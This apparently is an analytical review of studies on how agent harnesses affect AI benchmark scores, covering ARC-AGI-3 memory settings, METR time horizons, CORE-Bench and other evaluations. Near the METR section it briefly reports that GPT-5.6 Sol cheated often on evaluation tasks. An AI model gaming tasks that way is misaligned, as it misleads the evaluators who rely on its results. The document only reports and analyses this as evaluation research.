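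*AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested each pairing of model and harness three times on 100 video-editing tasks. GPT-5.5 did best in Codex on three of the four kinds of task. In one of those three, the agent picks the clip that matches each slot in a storyboard, and GPT-5.5 scored 38 in Codex, 37 in OpenCode and 18 in OpenClaw. The 20-point gap between Codex and OpenClaw may be due to how OpenClaw handles images, rather than to GPT-5.5 being better suited to Codex. OpenClaw passes images to a separate vision model, so GPT-5.5 never sees the clips, whereas OpenCode shows it the clips and did almost as well as Codex. GPT-5.5 did best in OpenClaw on the task of putting shuffled shots back in order, which depends more on the story than on fine visual detail.

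A model can also do much worse in its native harness than in others. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) had models answer legal questions by searching a file of rules. GPT-5.2 computed the right tax in 34.3% of cases in Codex, 51.4% in Terminus-2 and 60.0% in Terminus-KIRA. Terminus-2 is a plain terminal harness, and Terminus-KIRA is a version modified to stop agents from finishing too early. On airline baggage fees, GPT-5.2 got no cases right in Codex and 36.3% right in Terminus-KIRA. However, it predicted the outcomes of immigration appeals best in Codex.

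These gaps are less dramatic than they look. The percentages imply that the tax set had only 35 cases, of which GPT-5.2 solved 12, 18 and 21. The researchers also turned off the model's reasoning, which is an odd way to use Codex. Most of the open models did badly on the tax cases in Codex too. Qwen3-Coder-480B, for example, solved 8.6% of them in Codex and 34.3% in Claude Code. Codex was probably a poor harness for this work, whichever model it ran. GPT-5.2 could still have gained something from running in its own developer's harness, but too little to make up for the harness's weakness.

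### Interactions with no native harness involved

The largest interaction between model and harness in *Finding the Right Fit* involves OpenHands and Pi, not Claude Code or Codex. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in Pi. Claude led by 8 percentage points in OpenHands and trailed by 30 in Pi, so the gap between the models shifted by 38 points.

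The run logs show one possible cause of such a reversal. Pi's shell has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can use up the rest of the run without the model receiving any notice. This happened in 34 runs across two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its shell commands in Pi, which protected it. Codex's basic shell tool has a time-limit argument, so GPT may have learned to do this in training, though nobody has tested this. If so, training for one harness helped the model in another developer's harness.

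OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times. This cut off 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept making the same edit call with a required argument missing. Kimi K3 did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. A harness's default settings can therefore severely lower one model's score without affecting another's.

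In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) formally tested for an interaction, registering the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Three Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each had three attempts at 139 questions in three neutral harnesses. One harness was a ReAct loop, another had the model write a plan and then carry it out, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress.

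The test compares two statistical descriptions of the results. In the simpler one, changing the harness multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every model. The other allows a different factor for each combination of model and harness, which takes (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8 extra parameters. If there were no interaction, the statistic that measures the improvement in fit would be around 8. It was 83, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. This probably overstates the certainty somewhat, though 83 is still far above 8. The calculation allows for some questions being harder than others, but not for a particular model always failing a particular question.

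The effect of the harness also differed by developer. On the harder questions, excluding attempts affected by a technical fault, the three-role harness beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for the Claude models, 6 points for Gemini and 2 points for GPT-5.5. The Gemini and GPT-5.5 differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 depended on the harness most on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend on it less.

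This split may not be a sign of how Anthropic trains Claude. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool that used each provider's own search service where one existed, so some of the split may reflect the quality of those services. Reasoning was also off for every model. Starace's result shows that models respond differently to a change of harness, but not that any model is fitted to its developer's harness, because the test included none of those harnesses.

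### How often the native harness wins

These studies contain 18 comparisons in which a Claude or GPT model ran in its native harness and at least two others, counting each benchmark or kind of task separately. The native harness came first in 8. If the harnesses in each comparison had been equally good, it would have come first in about 5 by chance. The lead is slight, and the comparisons aren't independent, because several share the same model and runs.

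The results seem to differ between the two developers, however. Claude Code came first in 3 of 5 comparisons and beat the average alternative in all 5, by 5 to 16 points. Codex came first in 5 of 13, about as often as expected by chance, and scored anywhere from 10 points better to 28 points worse than the alternatives. In a decent neutral harness, a GPT model seems to lose little or nothing on average, while a Claude model may well lose several points.

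This result seems to conflict with Liu and Han's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 gained only about 2 points in Claude Code. Their coding tasks were easy for Opus, which left little room for a gap between harnesses. The tasks here are harder and more varied, so Claude Code's extra tools may matter more. Claude Code may also be a better harness for this kind of work, regardless of the model.

*PolyWorkBench* allows a rough check because it ran every model in Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scored 16.3 points higher there than its average in the other three harnesses, and Opus 4.7 scored 9.0 higher. The six models from other developers gained 3.0 on average. So on this benchmark, Claude Code is a slightly better harness in general, and the Claude models gain roughly another 6 to 13 points from it. That estimate includes the suspiciously low scores in Codex. Without Codex, Opus 4.8 still gains 13.2 points,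 but Opus 4.7 gains only 4.3, close to the 3.5 average for the other developers' models.

### Translation between providers' interfaces

The meaning of this result therefore depends on why Claude scores so low in Codex. Codex sends requests in the format of OpenAI's Responses interface, but Anthropic's models expect a different one, so a translation layer has to convert every tool call, result and piece of reasoning in both directions. If it loses the model's earlier reasoning or garbles a tool's description, the model does worse for reasons unrelated to its training. Thangarajah and colleagues had to drop Codex from their tests of open models after their translation layer reported success on every call while the agent produced no patches.

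The study plan in *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) pairs Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with each of four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi. It measures how often an agent opens a relevant skill, a file with instructions for a certain type of job, after seeing only the skill's name and description. Six of the eight pairings connect directly to the model's provider. The other two, Claude in Codex and GPT in Claude Code, are the only ones that use a rival's harness, and they go through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models and here translates between the two developers' formats. If a model opens fewer skills in a rival's harness, the plan gives no way to tell whether the harness or the translation is responsible.

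A test could separate them by running Claude twice in a neutral harness such as OpenCode, once directly and once through the endpoint that Codex uses. Any difference between the runs would come from the translation. None of these studies reports such a test.

The plan has another bias, which favours Claude in Claude Code. Lee and colleagues accept a task and its skill only if Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code opens the skill in all 60 trials. If it misses once, they look for faults in the wording or setup and may revise or replace the task or the skill. They collect fresh trials afterwards, which removes the effect of a lucky streak, but the wording will still suit Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code. GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex doesn't have to pass any such test.

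In the studies with results, translation can explain some of the gaps but probably not all of them. *PolyWorkBench* doesn't describe how its models reached the rival harnesses, but the GLM and DeepSeek models, which weren't built for Codex either, scored about as well there as in Claude Code. GPT-5.5's score didn't drop in Claude Code. Translation evidently doesn't have to lower scores, so any fault must have been specific to the connection between Codex and Claude. Starace's study had a specific fault of this kind. Anthropic's service returned an error code that Anthropic's own published software couldn't read, and the request failed. This mostly affected Claude models in the two harnesses with planning. Counting those attempts as failures halves Opus 4.7's largest gap, from 28 points to 14.

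*Finding the Right Fit* ran every pairing through OpenRouter, including the native ones, so routing can't have penalised only the alternative harnesses. Claude Code still beat the alternatives' average on all three benchmarks. Routing may have hurt Codex if OpenRouter failed to pass on something that OpenAI's harness relies on, such as retained reasoning. Cao and colleagues connected the Claude, GPT and Gemini models directly to their providers, and GPT-5.5 scored only one point higher in Codex than in OpenCode on the storyboard task.

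One training result suggests that a mismatch between a model and a rival's harness can be real. *Finding the Right Fit* cites Polar, a system that trains models by reinforcement learning inside unmodified harnesses. The same model gained 0.6 points from this training in its native harness, Qwen Code, and 22.6 points in Codex. A model that already fitted Qwen Code but was unfamiliar with Codex would produce this pattern. The training changed only the model, so the model must have learned to overcome much of its earlier weakness in Codex, though that could include learning to work around a faulty connection.

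## One benchmark, two ways of keeping memory: ARC-AGI-3

On ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games that prompted OpenAI's July disclosure, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The harnesses differed mainly in how much of its earlier work the model could still see. The gap may have little to do with training, because any player would do worse after losing its memory. OpenAI's remarks about training suggest a different explanation, that the model scored lower because it was tested in conditions it was not trained for.

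### The games and the score

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games, of which 25 are public. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, uses a "semi-private" set of 55 games for its official scores and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn, the player presses a key, selects a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by experimenting. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

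The score depends on how many actions the model needs. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above human efficiency. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last has five times the weight of the first. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

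Forgetting lowers a model's score sharply under this formula. A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as a person, perhaps because it keeps rediscovering the rules, scores 25%. A model that plays as efficiently as a person but completes only the first three of five levels scores 40%. A 37-point gap on this scale therefore does not mean that the model failed 37% more of the games, and it is not comparable to a 37-point gap in the share of programming tasks solved.

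### OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

ARC Prize originally told each model in its prompt that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. Private reasoning is not part of the reply, so it carried over only if the model wrote it there. The harness also had a limit of 175,000 characters. Each grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the limit left room for about 42 grids at most, although some games run to hundreds of turns.

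GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% under these conditions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributes this to the model's reasoning. GPT-5.5 would identify the right idea, then compare the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong without settling on a plan. Lost memory could also explain this, since a player who had to interpret the game afresh every turn might well do the same. It is a less natural explanation for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18% and tended to stick with a wrong theory.

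That analysis led OpenAI to examine the attempts of its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness. OpenAI reports that with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so it cannot be the baseline for this gain. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games. Scores on one set cannot be reliably converted to scores on the other. ARC Prize described the public games as materially easier in its April paper, but describes them as harder in its current testing policy.

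OpenAI changed both memory settings and says each helped, but it does not report a separate score for each. It also tested only one model, so the experiment cannot show whether another developer's model would have gained as much.

### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran a similar comparison itself, on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For GPT-6 Astra, this harness preserved the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize could not read, and compacted long conversations.

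ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
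| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The 37-point gap is between the best scores in the two harnesses, which come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points.

In the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort raised the score by 45 points, presumably because a model that thinks longer on each turn can reconstruct more of what it has lost. In the Provider Adapter harness, effort hardly changed the score, but scores there were already so close to 100% that they had little room to rise. The small differences among them mean little because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, and one game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points.

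The Provider Adapter harness also cost less at every setting. According to ARC Prize, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level in both harnesses, and on those it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness.

Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort. If the no-reasoning setting really turns private reasoning off, this could be because anything the model works out has to appear in its visible reply, where it can be kept as a note. But the Provider Adapter still added 61.5 points with no reasoning. Discarded private reasoning can't explain that gain if there was none to discard, so something else about the harnesses must matter a great deal, most likely how they handle long conversations.

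The harness doesn't account for all of Astra's progress. In the Standard harness, on the same set of games, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. But as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the comparison that spread after the launch, which The Next Web had also published, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. That comparison overstates the model's improvement, because part of the gain came from the change of harness.

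### Lost information or an unfamiliar format

If co-adaptation explains the gap, Astra plays worse in the Standard harness because the harness is unfamiliar to it, as a new editing tool would be. Lost information, by contrast, would make any model play worse in that harness, whatever its training.

The two explanations can overlap. The Standard harness lets a model save anything it writes down, so the loss depends partly on how well training has prepared the model to take notes. Instructions may help with this. ARC Prize announced a new prompt that explicitly invites models to carry notes forward in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000, so some early scores come from a less helpful prompt.

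Astra does take notes, and ARC Prize found them unusually dense. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. Good notes may be one reason Astra did so much better than Sol in the Standard harness, though they evidently did not replace everything the Provider Adapter kept.

The format of the moves is unlikely to be the cause. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the harness accepts an action as ordinary text or short structured data, and prompts the model again if the structured data is invalid. In ARC Prize's early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one public game without a special harness and 97.1% with one known as the Duke harness, so it could read the grid and send valid moves. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without that harness.

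### Claude Opus 5 in harnesses that Anthropic did not build

Results for Claude offer a partial check on the co-adaptation explanation. If a model could keep track of these games only with the memory features its developer trained it on, Claude should do poorly with an outsider's substitute. Two outside builders report nearly perfect scores:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5's score | Games | What the harness provides |
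|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 30.16% | 55 semi-private | No extra tools |
| NVIDIA's AVO | 100.00% | 25 public | A coding agent with persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls |
| Strands Agents | 99.95% | 25, evidently the public set | Shell, search and file tools, plus a log of the whole game |

These figures do not show that a better harness adds 70 points, because the official score comes from different games. The official score also covers only high reasoning effort, because the testing window was short, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Anyone can study the public games while building a harness, and ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. NVIDIA acknowledges most of this and warns that its run used a different reasoning setting and a very different system, and that the comparison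 with 30% does not measure what AVO contributed.

The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, are less careful. Their *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares their score directly with the official 30.16% without mentioning that the games differ. It also describes their harness as the one developers use in production every day, but their published code builds on PRO-LONG, a research harness for ARC-AGI-3, and has the model write its next moves into a file that the game program reads.

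Besides memory, both harnesses let Claude write and run code. In the Strands run, Claude wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games, so it could have a program search for a solution instead of reasoning it out. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, where it wrote maze solvers and simulators of enemy patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

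The Strands result is still informative about memory because the Strands code starts a new agent for each batch of moves, so Claude loses the private reasoning behind the previous batch. It keeps a searchable log of every board and move, along with its own files, and with those it finished every level. An agent evidently doesn't need its old reasoning in its original form if it has another record that is good enough.

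NVIDIA's comparison with another research system, VISTA, provides no evidence that Claude needs its native harness here either. VISTA ran Claude Opus 5 through Claude Code and completed all 183 public levels in 7,542 actions, while AVO completed them in 6,624, or 12% fewer. The systems differ in many other ways, including whether Claude saw the board as an image or as text, so the 12% difference is not a precise measure of Claude Code's effect.

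Agno, another company that makes agent software, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash improved from 37.33 to 96.42 after receiving notes that GPT-5.6 had written. This shows that plain text can help a model a lot, even when a rival's model wrote it. However, the notes were more like a walkthrough than a restored memory, because GPT-5.6 had learned from earlier play.

Together, these results make lost information more likely than training to be the main cause of the gap. They do not rule out a contribution from training, since none of the tests varied it and the builders who replaced the missing memory also added tools.

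### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive test would give a model the same information in two forms. In one condition, the model would play with its developer's own retained reasoning and compaction. In the other, the harness would copy the same reasoning into the conversation as ordinary text and condense old messages into a written summary. Both conditions would use the same games, prompt and effort level, with no extra tools.

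If the model scored about equally well in both versions, the Standard harness must have hurt it by removing information. A much lower score in the plain-text version would mean the model depends on the form of memory it trained with. Researchers would also need to switch retained reasoning and compaction on and off separately, since OpenAI and ARC Prize changed them together. They would need harder games or a weaker model than Astra too, because two scores near 100% could hide a real difference.

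OpenAI does not let outsiders read its models' private reasoning, so only OpenAI could run the exact test on GPT. Other researchers could run it on an open model whose reasoning they can see, then repeat it on a copy of that model trained without retained reasoning.

### What the benchmark should measure

OpenAI argues that evaluators should test a model the way people use it. Any programmer can turn on retained reasoning and compaction, and neither setting includes any information about ARC-AGI-3.

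ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it objects that people can raise a score by putting their own insight into a harness, so that the benchmark partly measures the people. Its early experiments support this, since researchers built harnesses around three public games and the results carried over very unevenly to the rest. ARC Prize also wants one interface for every developer's model so that scores are comparable, and it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win using only its own visible notes.

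The objection to human insight is convincing for harnesses built around the games, but it hardly applies to general memory features. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted this distinction in his reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

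Comparability remains the best argument for the Standard harness, but an identical interface can still disadvantage some models more than others. If one developer's model habitually writes its conclusions into its replies and another's keeps them in private reasoning, a harness that doesn't carry private reasoning from one move to the next disadvantages the second model more. The comparison with people is also awkward, because human testers could remember their thoughts between moves and models in the Standard harness can't, although the models can keep written notes and the testers could not.

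ARC Prize decided to publish both scores and label each with the harness used. It now uses one to compare models under the same minimal interface, and the other to measure how well each model performs with its developer's own memory features.

ARC Prize has not added the labels to every page. Its *Results* list, which runs to 20 November 2026, gives a single ARC-AGI-3 score per model and does not name the harness. The 7.78% listed for GPT-5.6 is the Standard score, while the 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter score. A reader who compares the two makes the same mistake that The Next Web had to correct. The list also gives 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, without indicating which kind of memory either model had.

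## What evaluators found when they tried the developers' harnesses

Most independent evaluators publish results from one harness, usually a neutral one, though ARC Prize now tests models in two kinds. A few evaluators have compared their harness with Claude Code or Codex. METR found no clear advantage for either product on METR's own tasks. A team at Princeton University found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved nearly twice as many tasks in Claude Code as in the team's own harness. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the reported gap falls between those two results. All three comparisons include Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so differences in the model's training can't explain why the results differ.

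### Time horizons in Claude Code and Codex

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR usually runs them in one of two neutral harnesses, a plain ReAct loop or Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, an advisor proposes a strategy, several agents suggest actions in parallel, and several more agents rate the suggestions. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

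In February 2026, METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its existing ones for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Preliminary measurements suggested that, of these two neutral harnesses, each model was already using the one that suited it better. This made the comparison slightly harder for the native harnesses than if METR had chosen one neutral harness in advance.

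METR used existing adapters to run Claude Code and Codex inside the Inspect framework, with two small changes. The agent received messages about its remaining token budget, and the software retried model requests that timed out. After the runs, METR read the transcripts of tasks on which a native harness had done much worse than the neutral one. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR corrected the scores. Any bias from this search would favour the native harnesses, because it started from tasks they had done badly on.

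METR compared the harnesses using a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment with a different selection of tasks. In its simplest form, a computer draws tasks at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as before, then recalculates both harnesses' time horizons. It does this many times and counts how often each harness has the longer time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% for GPT-5.

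A share near 50% means that the data favour neither harness. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant only if the share is above 97.5% or below 2.5%. GPT-5's result leans towards Triframe, but two equally good harnesses would produce a lean at least that strong, in either direction, about 29% of the time.

Neither share measures how large a difference the test could have missed, and METR's estimates have wide margins of error. Its 95% interval for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. Much of that error comes from the choice of tasks, which would affect both harnesses similarly, so a comparison on the same tasks is more precise than the interval suggests. Still, METR concludes only that the native harnesses aren't obviously better, not that the harnesses are equivalent.

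The native harnesses might have needed more tokens. METR had given each model the same budget in both harnesses, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. To check whether this was enough, it calculated how each agent would have done with smaller budgets, counting every unfinished run as a failure. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

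### What went wrong in the native harnesses

GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex with a short report to a nonexistent user, for example offering to commit its changes to Git. METR suggests that GPT-5 did not seem to detect that it was in an automated evaluation, and that the absence of a user may have made the situation unfamiliar. If so, a good fit with Codex could even lower a benchmark score, because people mostly use Codex interactively, and behaviour that works well with a user may not suit a task the model has to finish alone.

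Opus 4.5 sometimes followed its plan too rigidly. In one run it wrote a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR wonders whether the model is reluctant to uncheck completed items. If so, the to-do list in Claude Code would hurt its performance on such tasks. In another task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in an automated script and failed to print the results, so it learned nothing from them.

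These are impressions from individual runs, and Opus 4.5 may well make similar mistakes in ReAct. METR also considers its own adapters "rough around the edges" and thinks small changes, such as a prompt that discourages the agent from giving up early, could help the agents do moderately better in Claude Code and Codex.

### GPT-5 and the models trained for Codex

The February check left an important gap by testing GPT-5, a general model, but not GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI also offered. METR chose GPT-5 because it already had a Triframe result for that model. The METR researcher who ran the check concedes that GPT-5-Codex might be much better in Codex, but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.

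A harness could still have a large effect. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released three months later, at about 2 hours 42 minutes. That is an 18% increase, so a harness that doubled the horizon would matter far more than the difference between the two models.

An earlier check by METR, in November 2025, comes closer to filling this gap because it used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had trained partly for work in Codex. Yet the model's estimated time horizon was under an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual harness. METR also tried a simple harness with automatic compaction, a feature the model had been trained to use, and expected that harness to do worse than its usual one in a direct comparison too.

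This result is striking but not very reliable. Technical constraints kept METR from running all the harnesses on exactly the same tasks, and it calls the findings preliminary. METR suspects that Codex suits slightly different workflows from the ones METR's tasks require. A faulty connection may also have affected the result, since METR found scoring errors when it looked more closely at its Codex and Claude Code runs in February. The compaction harness had also received much less development than METR's usual one.

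METR had some reassurance that it wasn't missing an obvious way to improve performance. Before METR finished the evaluation, OpenAI told it that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, though METR did not verify this independently. METR's smaller experiments with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 in Claude Code hadn't produced major improvements either.

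### The complaint that METR underrates agents

Many programmers find these results hard to believe. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, argued that METR had been underestimating the best agents since Claude Code and Codex came out in May 2025. According to the post, what agents could do in practice changed dramatically between April and December 2025, and much of the change came from these harnesses rather than better models. The post called METR's own harness "almost certainly worse" and argued that a chart based on it would miss this change.

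The post originally claimed that METR did not test models in Claude Code or Codex. After commenters pointed out the February check, the post was corrected, and a METR employee confirmed that METR had tested both, along with other harnesses from the research literature. The post also wrongly described Inspect as a proprietary METR harness. Inspect is an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute develops and METR uses to run its harnesses (METR, 2026).

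The post's main evidence that GPT models do better in Codex was OpenAI's statement that it had optimised a model for Codex, and what the post called the general consensus. OpenAI may well have done this without producing a large advantage on METR's tasks. But the reply does not settle the matter for newer models, because the February check stopped at Claude Opus 4.5, and the post speculated that Opus 4.6 in Claude Code might already be too good for METR's tasks to measure.

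METR expected to repeat the comparison as new models came out. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received a guide from OpenAI on setting up the Codex harness for outside assessors, but its published results refer to its ReAct harness and include no comparison with Codex. How to score cheating created much more uncertainty in that evaluation than the choice of harness. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR believes the prompts in a harness can influence how often a model cheats, so this uncertainty may also depend partly on the harness.

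METR is open in principle to using harnesses other than its own. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks to pick a suitable harness, with Claude Code and Codex among the candidates, and to fix spurious failures. It then runs each of the main tasks six times. This is a reasonable safeguard against a badly mismatched harness, though a small set of tasks will reveal only large differences.

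### Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. In the Hard version, the agent gets a paper's code and has to install the software it depends on, run the code, and answer questions about the output and figures. The Princeton team runs the benchmark as part of its Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL. Its standard harness for this benchmark, CORE-Agent, uses an open-source library from Hugging Face that makes it easy to swap models.

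In late 2025, HAL reported that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher from outside the team, then ran the model in a harness based on Claude Code and got 78%. According to Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), the HAL team spent three days checking his results and confirmed them.

Carlini also submitted results for three older Claude models. HAL's pages on *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* give these percentages of tasks solved:

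| Model | CORE-Agent | CORE-Agent, high reasoning | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 77.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 44.4 | 62.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 42.2 |

Claude Code did better than CORE-Agent with three of the four models, but not with Opus 4.1. Kapoor writes that CORE-Agent beat Claude Code by almost 10 points with that model, but this is true only of the better of the model's two CORE-Agent runs. In the other run, which gave the model a budget of 4,096 tokens for reasoning, it got the same score as in Claude Code.

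Each figure in the table comes from a single run on 45 tasks, so each task counts for 2.2 percentage points. Opus 4.1 solved four more tasks in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, a difference that could easily be chance. Its CORE-Agent run with more reasoning also solved four fewer tasks than its other run there, which is probably chance, since more reasoning would not normally make a model worse. Sonnet 4's 13-point gain is uncertain too, because 45 tasks are too few to detect a gap of that size reliably. But Opus 4.5 solved 35 tasks in Claude Code and 19 in CORE-Agent, and ordinary variation between runs is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

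Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code despite costing less to run. On HAL's leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, the estimated cost was $87 for the Claude Code run, compared with $153 and $169 for the two CORE-Agent runs. These estimates leave out discounts for cached text, so the actual difference may have been larger or smaller.

### Correcting the grades by hand

Carlini also noticed that the benchmark was rejecting correct answers. When the team built CORE-Bench, it ran the code for each task three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the results. If all three runs gave the same number, the range was a single value, so a tiny rounding difference could make a correct answer count as wrong. Some questions also had more than one valid interpretation, and the grader accepted only one.

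After checking the answers by hand, the team marked Opus 4.5 as correct on eight affected tasks. It removed another task because the paper's code downloads data from an address that no longer works. This raised the score in Claude Code from 77.8% to 95.5%, or 42 of the 44 remaining tasks. (Adding eight to the original 35 would give 43, so the automatic grader had presumably accepted one of the eight already.)

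The fair comparison is between 42.2% with CORE-Agent and 77.8% with Claude Code, because the same automatic grader produced both. The 95.5% includes corrections to the automatic grades, while the 42.2% does not. Grading errors cannot explain the gap between the two harnesses. Even if correcting all eight tasks had added eight successes in CORE-Agent, the model would have solved only 27 of 44 tasks, or 61%, which is still 34 points below its corrected score in Claude Code.

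The grading errors may have hidden part of Claude Code's advantage, because they penalise stronger agents more. When the team designed the benchmark, the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, and few got far enough for these faults to matter. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code often found a valid method that the designers had not expected, and the grader marked the result wrong.

### Tuning for Claude Code or outdated instructions

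Kapoor is unsure what caused the gap and offers two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models for Claude Code much better than it tuned their predecessors, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

The scores fit both explanations about equally well. In Claude Code, the two 4.5 models gained 36 and 18 points over their better CORE-Agent runs, while Sonnet 4 gained 13 and Opus 4.1 lost 9. Better tuning in the 4.5 generation would produce this order. But Opus 4.5, the newer model, also scored no higher in CORE-Agent than Opus 4.1, and 9 points lower than Opus 4.1's better run, as would happen if CORE-Agent were holding the stronger model back. Sonnet 4's gain, if real, shows that Claude Code could also help a model from before the 4.5 generation.

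Only the first hypothesis is about fit between Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. The second is that a neutral harness has gone out of date, and new instructions could fix that for every developer's models. Testing another developer's model in Claude Code could help distinguish between them. GPT-5 scored 26.7% in CORE-Agent, so it had plenty of room to improve. If it also gained about 30 points in Claude Code, CORE-Agent would look like a poor harness for any strong model. If it gained little, the case for tuning would be much stronger, provided that the connection between GPT-5 and Claude Code worked properly. HAL's results for Claude Code cover only Claude models.

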